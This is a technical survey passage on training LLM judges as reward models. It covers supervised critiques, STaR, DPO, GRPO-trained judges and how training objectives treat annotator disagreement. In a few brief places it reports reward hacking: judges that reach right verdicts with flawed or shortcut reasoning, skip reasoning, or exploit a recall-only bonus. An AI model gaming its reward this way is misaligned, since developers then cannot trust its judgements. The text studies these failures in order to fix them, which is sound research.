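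A judge that reads both answers together doesn't have to give each one a separate score. Suppose three readers rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so they predict 50% for every pair, but a judge can predict 67% for each of these majority preferences. However, best-of-N still needs a ranking, and a judge can also produce cycles where the readers' preferences have none.

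Giving the verdict immediately does not seem to reduce accuracy. Mahan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Before training, its immediate verdicts were right on 52% of held-out pairs, barely better than guessing. Training on the verdict token raised this to between 73% and 74%, about the same as a Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench, the trained judge beat the Bradley–Terry model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also trains judges without written reasoning and uses their confidence as the reward for a policy.

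### Learning to write a critique

Some errors are hard to find without working through the answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. A solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. A verifier with a scoring layer gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while one that first wrote out a check of each step gave it 0.0015.

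To train a judge to write such checks, developers use a target that contains a critique $c$ followed by the verdict, and add the losses for the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(c\mid s)-\log\pi(v\mid s,c).$$

The first part is a sum over the critique's tokens. If the critique has 99 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes one of the 100 terms, so training mostly teaches the model to write critiques like those in the training data.

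Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the critiques for the maths problems. Keeping only the critiques that ended in the right verdict didn't ensure good reasoning, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. If a teacher model can reliably assess 40% of the solutions and guesses about the rest, it gets 70% of the verdicts right, and 43% of the critiques that pass the filter come from guesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini a correct solution for comparison, which improved the trained verifier significantly. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, perhaps because the critiques contained different mistakes.

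To score a solution, the trained verifier writes 32 critiques and averages the probability it assigns to "Yes" after each one. On college mathematics, using it to choose among 32 solutions gave the right answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a verifier with a scoring layer. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2024 design by Ankner and colleagues that keeps the scoring layer. A language model writes a critique, and the layer takes the critique as input and outputs a number. The critiques used for training came from a much more capable model, and the scoring layer was trained on preferences in the usual way.

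*MM-RLHF* (2025) uses a similar design for answers about images, with critiques based on human annotations. The annotators' short notes were poor training targets by themselves, so the language model learned from expanded versions. During training, the scoring layer receives critiques from the dataset, but in use it receives critiques generated by the language model. If the generated critiques are worse, the layer may rely on them too much, because it was never trained on bad critiques.

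### Human feedback in HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human critiques on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3*. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part, and the cleaned dataset covers 81,642 answers. For each answer, three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words, beginning by stating that it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The Nvidia team then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write such feedback.

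A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict explains it and can't influence it. But putting the verdict first lets a developer read the probabilities of the five helpfulness levels without waiting for the critique.

Nvidia also used the feedback as instructions for a second model that edits the answer. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, editing with feedback scored 86.4 and editing without it scored 84.5, but the error ranges overlapped. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without feedback did better. Much of the generated feedback described the answer's quality without suggesting an improvement. The edit model normally received three pieces of feedback, and the researchers estimate that about two were useful.

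The dataset keeps each person's critique as a separate target, so training doesn't average their opinions. But the researchers first filtered out most of the disagreement, as Nvidia had done for HelpSteer2. They had inspected some of the outlying judgements and found these tended to be mistaken.

### Ratings from several people as one target

If a dataset preserves individual ratings, the target can be a whole distribution. Suppose that of five annotators, three call an answer mostly helpful, one partially helpful and one slightly helpful. The loss is then

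$$-0.6\log p_{\text{mostly}}-0.2\log p_{\text{partially}}-0.2\log p_{\text{slightly}},$$

and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares. Training on the five judgements one at a time gives the same average loss, so an ordinary judge can learn the distribution without a new kind of output. The five-way classifier in *Diverging Preferences* learns from distributions of this kind. A soft label works the same way with two verdict tokens.

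*Think-RM* (2025) describes judges that compare two answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The sign shows which answer is better, and the size shows by how much. Readers split 60–40 over both the two news summaries and the two political jokes from earlier, but on this scale their votes would be at −1 and 1 for the summaries and at −3 and 3 for the jokes. A judge trained on the individual votes could learn this difference.

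Common ways of cleaning the data would remove this difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 comparisons on the same −3 to 3 scale, kept the three closest votes on each and rounded their average. If three of five annotators gave the jokes −3 and the other two gave them 3, the filter would keep only the three votes of −3, and the final label would be the same as if all five had voted −3.

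### Training on the judge's own reasoning

Developers can also train a judge on reasoning it wrote itself. Mahan and colleagues adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method for problems with known answers. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each pair. The developers discard the judgements with wrong verdicts, fine-tune the judge on the rest, and repeat with the updated judge.

Plain STaR learns nothing from a pair that the judge gets wrong. One remedy, post-rationalisation, gives a model the right verdict and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Another is to train on the wrong judgements as well, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. For a right judgement $j_w$ and a wrong judgement $j_l$ of the same pair, the DPO loss is

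$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(j_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(j_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference version of the judge. If training has doubled the probability of the right judgement and halved that of the wrong one, then at $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626.

STaR and DPO on judgements fall between supervised and reinforcement learning. As in reinforcement learning, the judge generates its own training data, and the verdicts determine which judgements become more likely. But within each round the selected judgements are fixed targets, and the loss can be differentiated directly. If developers collected new judgements after every small update, STaR would become a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Pan and colleagues describe DPO as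 efficient and stable, but note that its fixed pairs can't adapt as the model changes during training.

In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict improved when it was trained on wrong judgements as well as right ones. Before training, it was right on 67.8% of the held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Plain STaR, which trains only on right judgements, left accuracy at 67.4%, while DPO, which uses both, raised it to 73.9%. A judge trained to give only the verdict, without reasoning, did about as well. On RewardBench, the DPO judge scored 81.9% and the judge without reasoning scored 78.9%.

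Reasoning from other sources transferred less well. A judge trained on post-rationalised reasoning matched DPO on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Training only on GPT-4's reasoning gave 62.6% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied the reasoning for only the first round and the judge then trained on its own, accuracy rose over three rounds from 62.9% to 71.7% on UltraFeedback and from 69.6% to 78.3% on RewardBench.

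Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge learns to reproduce another model's reasoning on familiar pairs but reasons differently on new tasks, which makes its training less useful there. Further rounds of self-training don't always help. With Llama-3.1-70B as the first teacher, RewardBench accuracy fell over those rounds from 77.1% to 63.4%.

STaR's filter checks only the verdict, so it can't remove bad reasoning that ends in a correct one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested how common this is by comparing judges' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3. They found flawed critiques alongside correct verdicts 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. A language model made the comparisons, and it may have marked down sound arguments that no annotator had mentioned. Wrong verdicts nearly always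 came with flawed critiques. This may help explain why DPO did better than plain STaR, since the judgements DPO trains against are reliably bad.

### Costs and limits

Supervised training is relatively stable and compute-efficient because the model doesn't have to generate text while it learns, and every example provides a gradient from the start. STaR and DPO lose part of this advantage because the judge first has to generate its own training data.

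The compute needed to run a trained reward model depends on what it was trained to output. A model that uses a scoring layer or gives its verdict immediately needs one pass through the network. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a judge that writes a critique needs over 100 times as much compute, and averaging over 32 critiques multiplies this further.

Writing a critique before the verdict can also make the score less informative. According to *RRC*, the probabilities of the verdict tokens often collapse after reasoning. If the critique concludes that A is better, the judge gives "A" a probability near 1, even when the comparison was close. Averaging over several critiques can restore some of the uncertainty. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.99 after 20 of 32 critiques and 0.01 after the other 12, the average is 0.62. But this average mainly measures how often the judge's reasoning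 favours A, which may differ from the share of people who prefer A.

The critique may not be the reason for the verdict. The loss for the verdict depends on the two answers as well as the critique, so a judge can learn to favour the longer answer and write a plausible critique to match. This would fit the targets well if the longer answers in the training data usually won.

Supervised models also learn consistent errors in their targets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, is known to prefer its own answers, and a reward model can learn that preference from the labels. The model that writes critiques matters too. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), critiques from GPT-4 Turbo generally helped a small reward model more than critiques from weaker models did.

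A model can also learn its targets well and still score poorly on a test that measures something else. A 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model that Nvidia trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference's coding comparisons was right on just 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench. The annotators' instructions covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench measures only correctness.

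## Fitting reward models by reinforcement learning

When developers train a judge model by reinforcement learning, the judge takes the place that the policy has in RLHF. It writes reasoning and a verdict on each preference pair, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. If $j$ is the whole written judgement and $R(j)$ its reward, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi}\left[R(j)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

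which is the objective from policy training, with the judge as $\pi$ and a frozen copy of the judge from before this stage as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward comes from a fixed label instead of another model's estimate, so the judge can't raise it by finding answers that a reward model overrates. But it can still earn the reward with bad reasoning.

### GRPO step by step

Most of these judges learn by GRPO. For each training pair, the method works as follows:

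1. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each judgement a reward, for example 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
3. It converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, $A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/\sigma$, where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The update makes every token in a judgement with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a judgement with a negative advantage less likely.

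Suppose the judge writes eight judgements and five reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625\times 0.375}\approx 0.484$. Each right judgement has an advantage of $0.375/0.484\approx +0.775$, and each wrong one has $-0.625/0.484\approx -1.291$. Some developers use rewards of 1 and −1 instead, which give the same advantages because step 3 removes the scale.

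If only one of the eight judgements is right, its advantage is +2.646 and the others get −0.378, so a rare success has more influence than a routine one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the pair and the compute used to write those judgements is wasted.

The full formula limits how far one group can change the judge. With $G$ judgements, where judgement $i$ has $|j_i|$ tokens, GRPO maximises

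$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(\omega_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\omega_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right),$$

minus the KL penalty. Here $\omega_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a right judgement gains nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and the push against a token in a wrong judgement stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. PPO has a similar limit, but it also trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose.

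None of these steps requires an example of good reasoning, so developers can use any preference dataset, including the many that record only a choice. The advantage applies to the reasoning as well as the verdict, so over many groups, reasoning that tends to end in right verdicts becomes more likely. But if a judgement contains one insightful observation and four irrelevant ones, all five get the same advantage. The reward also depends only on the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split trains the judge exactly as a unanimous vote does.

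### The judges of 2025

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the answers, and then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It can therefore rate one answer or several.

An early test suggested that principles are useful mainly when they fit the prompt. Gemma-2-27B, the language model DeepSeek-GRM is built on, judged 59.1% of RewardBench's hard chat questions correctly without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and kept only if they had led GPT-4o to the right scores. This filtering requires the label, which new answers don't have, so Liu and colleagues trained the model to write better principles unaided.

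They first fine-tuned the judge on its own successful judgements, much as STaR does, leaving out prompts that it always got right. Then they applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 68.8% after fine-tuning and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%. A Bradley–Terry model with the same base and compatible data averaged 68.6%. It did better than the judge on questions with checkable solutions (66.7% against 59.8%) and worse on RMB (57.9% against 69.0%).

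DeepSeek-GRM performs better when it judges the same answers several times and adds up the scores. Reinforcement learning raised its average from 67.8% to 67.9% with one randomly sampled judgement, and from 69.3% to 70.6% with eight. The training may have made the judgements complement each other better, more than it improved each one. With 32 judgements, the average reached 71.0%, or 72.8% when a separate single-score model selected the better half of them.

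In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters that first classify each prompt. For maths, code and other reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion. The judges learned this routine from about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were then trained with GRPO on part of an 80,000-pair Skywork set, plus 8,000 coding pairs and 10,000 maths pairs.

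Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| GRPO only | 89.5% |
| GRPO, with rubrics | 90.1% |
| GRPO, with rubrics and sorting of prompts | 90.8% |
| All of these, after learning from stronger models' judgements | 91.4% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it provided 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. The examples from stronger models made training steadier. Without them, a 14-billion-parameter judge's reward dropped sharply near the end. Supervised training on the verdicts alone also reached 90.9% on RewardBench, so that benchmark hardly separates the two methods. The gap was wider on RMB, 65.9% against 73.0%.

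Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the best RM-R1 judge scored 81.5%, compared with 78.8% for INF-ORM, a single-score model with 70 billion parameters. RM-R1's lead came from RM-Bench, where it was right on 91.8% of the maths questions. INF-ORM scored higher on RewardBench, with 95.1% to RM-R1's 90.9%.

Three other projects appeared at about the same time. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta made more training data by turning prompts, with or without checkable answers, into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. Their judges learned to outline criteria, compare the answers with a reference answer of their own, and recheck whether the answers were correct. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 beat o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the larger DeepSeek-R1. *Think-RM* uses supervised fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning with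 a rule-based reward. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses its model, RRM, to run knockout tournaments between eight solutions to a maths problem, and accuracy rises from round to round.

Simple rewards have worked well. *Think Twice* (2025) compares several designs and finds that a reward for the right verdict plus a format check works best. Without the format check, the judge learned to skip the reasoning. Rewarding it for predicting exact scores also did worse, since the test measured only whether it picked the winner. But Chen and colleagues found that a format reward made no significant difference, because their judge had already learned the format from examples. Liu and colleagues used a larger KL penalty to keep the output in the required format.

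Later tests were less favourable to the 2025 judges. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues compared reward models on seven sets of preference data. RM-R1 and RRM improved on the reasoning models they were built from, by 5 to 7 points at 7 billion parameters and 3 to 4 points at 32 billion. The larger RM-R1 averaged 70.4% and the larger RRM 70.1%, but INF-ORM scored 71.8%, reversing the order Chen and colleagues found. A single-score Skywork model with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7%, about ten points more than either 7-billion-parameter judge. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own judge, but they had no obvious reason to favour single-score models.

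### What developers report using

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on a Russian-language reasoning model, describes a single-score reward model made from Qwen3-32B and a regression head. The developers trained it on tournaments between answers from models of similar size, so that the better answer would often win by only a small margin. They then used it to select the highest- and lowest-scoring of $N$ answers to each instruction.

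*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, by contrast, describes the reinforcement-trained judge with the 4-point reward for a correct ranking. DeepSeek-V4's policy serves as its own judge, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Three cases are too few to show which approach is more common. A research paper on a judge also doesn't show that the company uses it to train its products. In 2025, Liu and colleagues still listed using judges like DeepSeek-GRM in policy training as future work.

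### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues cite RM-R1's comparison of two lists of sickle-cell symptoms as an example of good judging. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the right answer, partly because the other listed vision loss, which RM-R1 called atypical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and some patients do lose vision. RM-R1 would have earned the same reward without this doubtful argument.

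Like STaR, GRPO can't filter out lucky guesses. Eight random guesses about one pair are all right or all wrong in only one of 128 groups on average, so a group nearly always produces nonzero advantages, which favour whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. This rarely happens with open-answer maths problems, where Wang and colleagues found very few right answers with invalid reasoning.

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team measured this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by comparing judges' reasons with those that human annotators gave in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each human explanation into points, and another language model counted how many the judge had found. One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators' four points included a missing product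 name and a broken length limit. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer, but o3 found three of the points, while o3-mini found none and praised the emoji and clear labels instead.

The Qwen researchers call this "deceptive alignment", although the judge has only learned a shortcut. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later.

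### Rewarding the reasons

Both Alibaba teams proposed a reward that also covers the judge's reasons. In the version from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, unreadable output earns −1, a wrong verdict earns 0, and a right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points match the annotator's with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines recall (the share of the annotator's points that the judge found) with precision (the share of the judge's points that match the annotator's).

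Suppose an annotator made three points and the judge makes two, both of which match. Precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8, so the judge gets the bonus. If it adds eight irrelevant points, F1 falls to 0.31 and it gets no bonus. A bonus based on recall alone would not have penalized the irrelevant points, and the researchers found that such a bonus tended to cause reward hacking.

The human explanations matter because language models check critiques poorly without them. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as right or wrong. GPT-5-mini matched their labels 49.0% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, and 85.7% when it compared their main points with the human explanation. The gap is large, although such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

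Most preference datasets don't include explanations, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the judge's critique, and used its predictions for pairs without human explanations. MetaRM has to keep learning during training, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. Giving the bonus only where explanations existed did worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

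Trained on 164,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored higher on all seven benchmarks than an otherwise identical judge trained only on verdicts. The published averages are 64.8% and 61.6%, but the first judge's seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, slightly higher than INF-ORM.

The benefit was larger when Wang and colleagues used the judges to select code. The language model that wrote the programs solved 77.1% of the problems without a judge. Choosing the best of eight programs with the verdict-only judge lowered this to 75.0%, while the judge trained on explanations raised it to 86.0%. They also trained a policy with each judge. On average across four evaluator language models, the policy trained with the explanation-trained judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and it wrote shorter answers.

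The Qwen team's "hybrid reward" is stricter. It multiplies the verdict's reward (1 or 0) by a score for the list of reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons gets 0. The score is the average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Dividing the sum of the two by four, the number of the annotator's reasons, gives a score of $(1+2/3)/4\approx 0.42$. If the matches came fourth and fifth, the score would be $(1/4+2/5)/4\approx 0.16$. Eight right verdicts can therefore get different rewards, so GRPO can still train the judge on pairs it always gets right.

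Rewarding the judge for its reasons can't replace rewarding it for its verdict. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasoning.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with this reward, and again with a reward for verdicts only. On JudgeBench, the new reward raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The gains on RM-Bench were 3.1 and 2.2 points. They also measured the effect on the reasons:

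| Training | Human reasons found, HelpSteer3 | Human reasons found, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Both rewards led to almost the same accuracy on the training pairs, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the decline. On creative writing, which the training explanations didn't cover, the new reward mostly prevented the decline but barely improved on the untrained judge. Yet policies trained with the two judges differed most on creative writing. On that part of Arena Hard v2, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error ranges.

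A judge that matches an annotator's reasons may not have relied on them, since it could learn to list the points that annotators usually make. It also gets no reward for a sound reason that no annotator mentioned. The method works best where people agree. For the creative-writing test, three annotators assessed each of 350 examples, and the team kept only the 207 on which all three agreed.

### A judge for stories

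Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used supervised and reinforcement learning on different parts of one dataset. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better of two story continuations in more than 4,000 pairs, without explaining why. Gemini 2.5 Pro then analyzed and judged each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers kept its analyses for supervised fine-tuning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400. The remaining pairs had no reasoning good enough to copy, but the researchers could still use their labels for reinforcement learning with GRPO. They also added pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders.

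Li and colleagues also adjusted the reward for confidence, measured by how predictable the judge's text was. A correct verdict earns 0.5 if the judge was confident and 1.5 if it wasn't. A wrong verdict loses 1.5 if the judge was confident and 1 if it wasn't. The update subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct and half are confident. The mean reward is 1, so the confident judgements have an advantage of −0.5, and training makes them less likely even though they were correct. Li and colleagues intend the lower reward for confident, correct verdicts to prevent overfitting on patterns the judge has already learned.

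On 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters, GRPO raised the judges' accuracy from 58.2% to 64.5% at 7 billion parameters, from 61.8% to 66.7% at 14 billion, and from 63.1% to 68.3% at 32 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. Human readers preferred stories from a policy trained with the largest judge 62.7% of the time over those from one trained with a Bradley–Terry model.

That Bradley–Terry model was a weak baseline, with 54.1% accuracy on the same 500 pairs. Single-score models can do better at judging fiction. On LitBench, another creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues measured 71.6% for ArmoRM and 69.3% for the larger RM-R1. The storytelling judge's reward also depends only on its verdict. Supervised fine-tuning improves the judge's reasoning before the GRPO stage, but nothing in that stage stops the reasoning from getting worse.

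### Compute and answer order

Writing the judgements takes most of the training time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one training step for a 7-billion-parameter judge with a verdict-only reward took 156 seconds, including 95 seconds to write the judgements and 2 to check the verdicts. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, writing took 376 of 655 seconds. Rewarding the reasons lengthened the steps to 196 and 766 seconds, even with much of the extra work running in parallel. Writing more judgements per pair would take longer, though Li and colleagues found little benefit beyond eight.

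The trained judge is also slow to use. Chen and colleagues varied RM-R1's output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. In an October 2026 scaling study, Raychev and colleagues examine when a judge's reasoning is worth the compute.

A judge that compares pairs has to write many judgements to rank a group of answers. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgements, while a single-score model needs 16 quick passes. A knockout tournament takes only 15 judgements, but it is designed to find a winner, and policy training needs a reward for every answer. Li and colleagues compare each answer with one randomly chosen answer from the group, and give it 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. If the chosen answer is the best in the group, all the others get −1 and the policy can't learn which of them is better. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a system that selects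 opponents as answers arrive and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which reduces the written judgements to one number per answer.

Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, which Pan and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of AI feedback. Ordinary GRPO may fail to correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Such a judge gives eight identical verdicts on every pair, so the rewards for each pair are all 1 or all 0 and the advantages are all zero. Putting both orders of a pair into one group would fix this, because the judge would be right in one order and wrong in the other, giving advantages of +1 and −1.

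Developers can reduce the effect of position bias at inference by running the model on both orders of the answers, which doubles the compute. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each of DeepSeek-GRM's judgements, so a preference for one position tends to cancel out when they add up the scores.

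## What each training objective does to disagreement and uncertainty

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer uses each person's vote as a separate training label. Supervised learning on these votes teaches a judge to give A a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning on the same votes, with a reward for matching the label, teaches the judge to choose A every time. This difference remains however well the judge reasons, because the two objectives have different optimal outputs.

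### Log-loss and the accuracy reward

Let $q$ be the probability that the judge's verdict is A. Supervised learning minimises the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave the label. If 60% of the votes are for A, the average log-loss is $-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$. A reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 for missing it averages $0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$.

| Probability of verdict A | Average log-loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
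|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.60 |

When 60% of votes go to A and 40% to B, a judge minimizes log-loss by giving A a probability of 60%, because log-loss heavily penalizes near-certainty in A whenever a vote goes to B. The average reward rises linearly with the probability of choosing A, so it is highest at 100%. A judge that chose A 60% of the time would match only 52% of the votes, while one that always chose A would match 60%. Always choosing the majority answer earns the most reward for any majority, even 51–49.

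With soft labels, always choosing the majority verdict still earns the most reward on average. If verdict A earns 0.6 and verdict B earns 0.4, the average reward for each is the same as with individual votes.

Log-loss preserves the split in people's votes only if the labels contain it. If the developer replaces the votes with the majority's choice, both objectives are optimized by giving that choice 100%. The judge also has to be able to predict the split from the text. If it can't distinguish pairs that split 60–40 from equally common pairs that split 90–10, log-loss trains it to output 75% for both. Its probability then mixes disagreement between people with the judge's own uncertainty.

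### What a KL penalty changes

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which stops the judge from moving all the way to the majority verdict. The same formula applies as in policy training, with each verdict's average reward $R$ multiplying its starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ before rescaling. For the 60–40 pair, the odds of A are therefore

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(0.6-0.4)/\beta}.$$

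If the judge starts at 50% and $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $e^2\approx 7.39$, so $q=7.39/8.39\approx 0.88$. Other votes and penalties give these probabilities of verdict A:

| Vote | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 55% | 88% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 90–10 | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100–0 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

No single value of the penalty $\beta$ reproduces every split in the votes. At $\beta=0.5$, the judge happens to reproduce votes that are nearly even, but it gives only 88% probability to an answer that everyone prefers. *Beyond Correctness* describes training a judge with $\beta=0.01$. At that value, the judge gives almost all the probability to the majority's answer even when the vote is 60–40.

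The judge's final probability depends on its starting probability as well as on the votes. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same 60–40 vote, a judge that started at 80% for A would end at 97%, and one that started at 20% would end at 65%. A developer who sees 88% therefore can't work out what share of people prefer A without knowing where the judge started.

These figures also assume that training uses unscaled rewards. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which strengthens the push towards the majority verdict once most of the judgements in the group agree. With a penalty of 0.1 and groups of eight, a judge that writes only a verdict would choose the majority verdict on the 60–40 pair about 99.5% of the time, instead of 88%.

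### Sampled verdicts and divided people

When a judge compares the same two answers repeatedly, the share of its verdicts for one answer can differ from the share of people who prefer it. Suppose it compares two proofs 100 times and chooses A 60 times. If only A is valid, everyone who checks the proofs carefully will prefer A, and the 40 verdicts for B are mistakes. With two jokes, the judge may correctly predict every time that most readers prefer the first, and choose it all 100 times, although 40% of readers prefer the second.

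*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with an item on which 40% of annotators reject the majority label. A model that is 100% confident in the majority label is perfectly calibrated about which label the majority chose, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagreed.

They also compared two ways of using a language model to predict human disagreement: asking it directly what share of annotators would choose a label, and asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. The tests covered hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. On items that strongly divided annotators, asking directly gave a share closer to the real one in 98.3% of 120 comparisons. Counting worked better for predicting the majority's choice.

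We should expect that result. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would give the same label all ten times, so improving its answers would make the count a less accurate measure of disagreement.

### Whether reasoning narrows the verdicts

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how writing an explanation affects a judge's verdict probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi prompted existing language models to score answers from 1 to 9 or to choose the better of two, with and without first writing a short explanation. The table gives the average standard deviation of the verdict on RewardBench, with every scale converted to 0–1.

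| Judge and task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The spread shrank in every setting measured, but each judge generated only one explanation per judgement, always taking the most likely next word. Different explanations might have led to different verdicts, and the measured spread leaves out that variation. For the judge described earlier, which put almost all its probability on A after 20 of 32 critiques and on B after the other 12, reading a single judgement would miss about 96% of the variance.

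Narrower verdicts often made the judges less accurate. When the judges gave scores and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it scored answers one at a time. But explanations usually helped when a judge chose between two answers. Without them, the accuracy of the small judge Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

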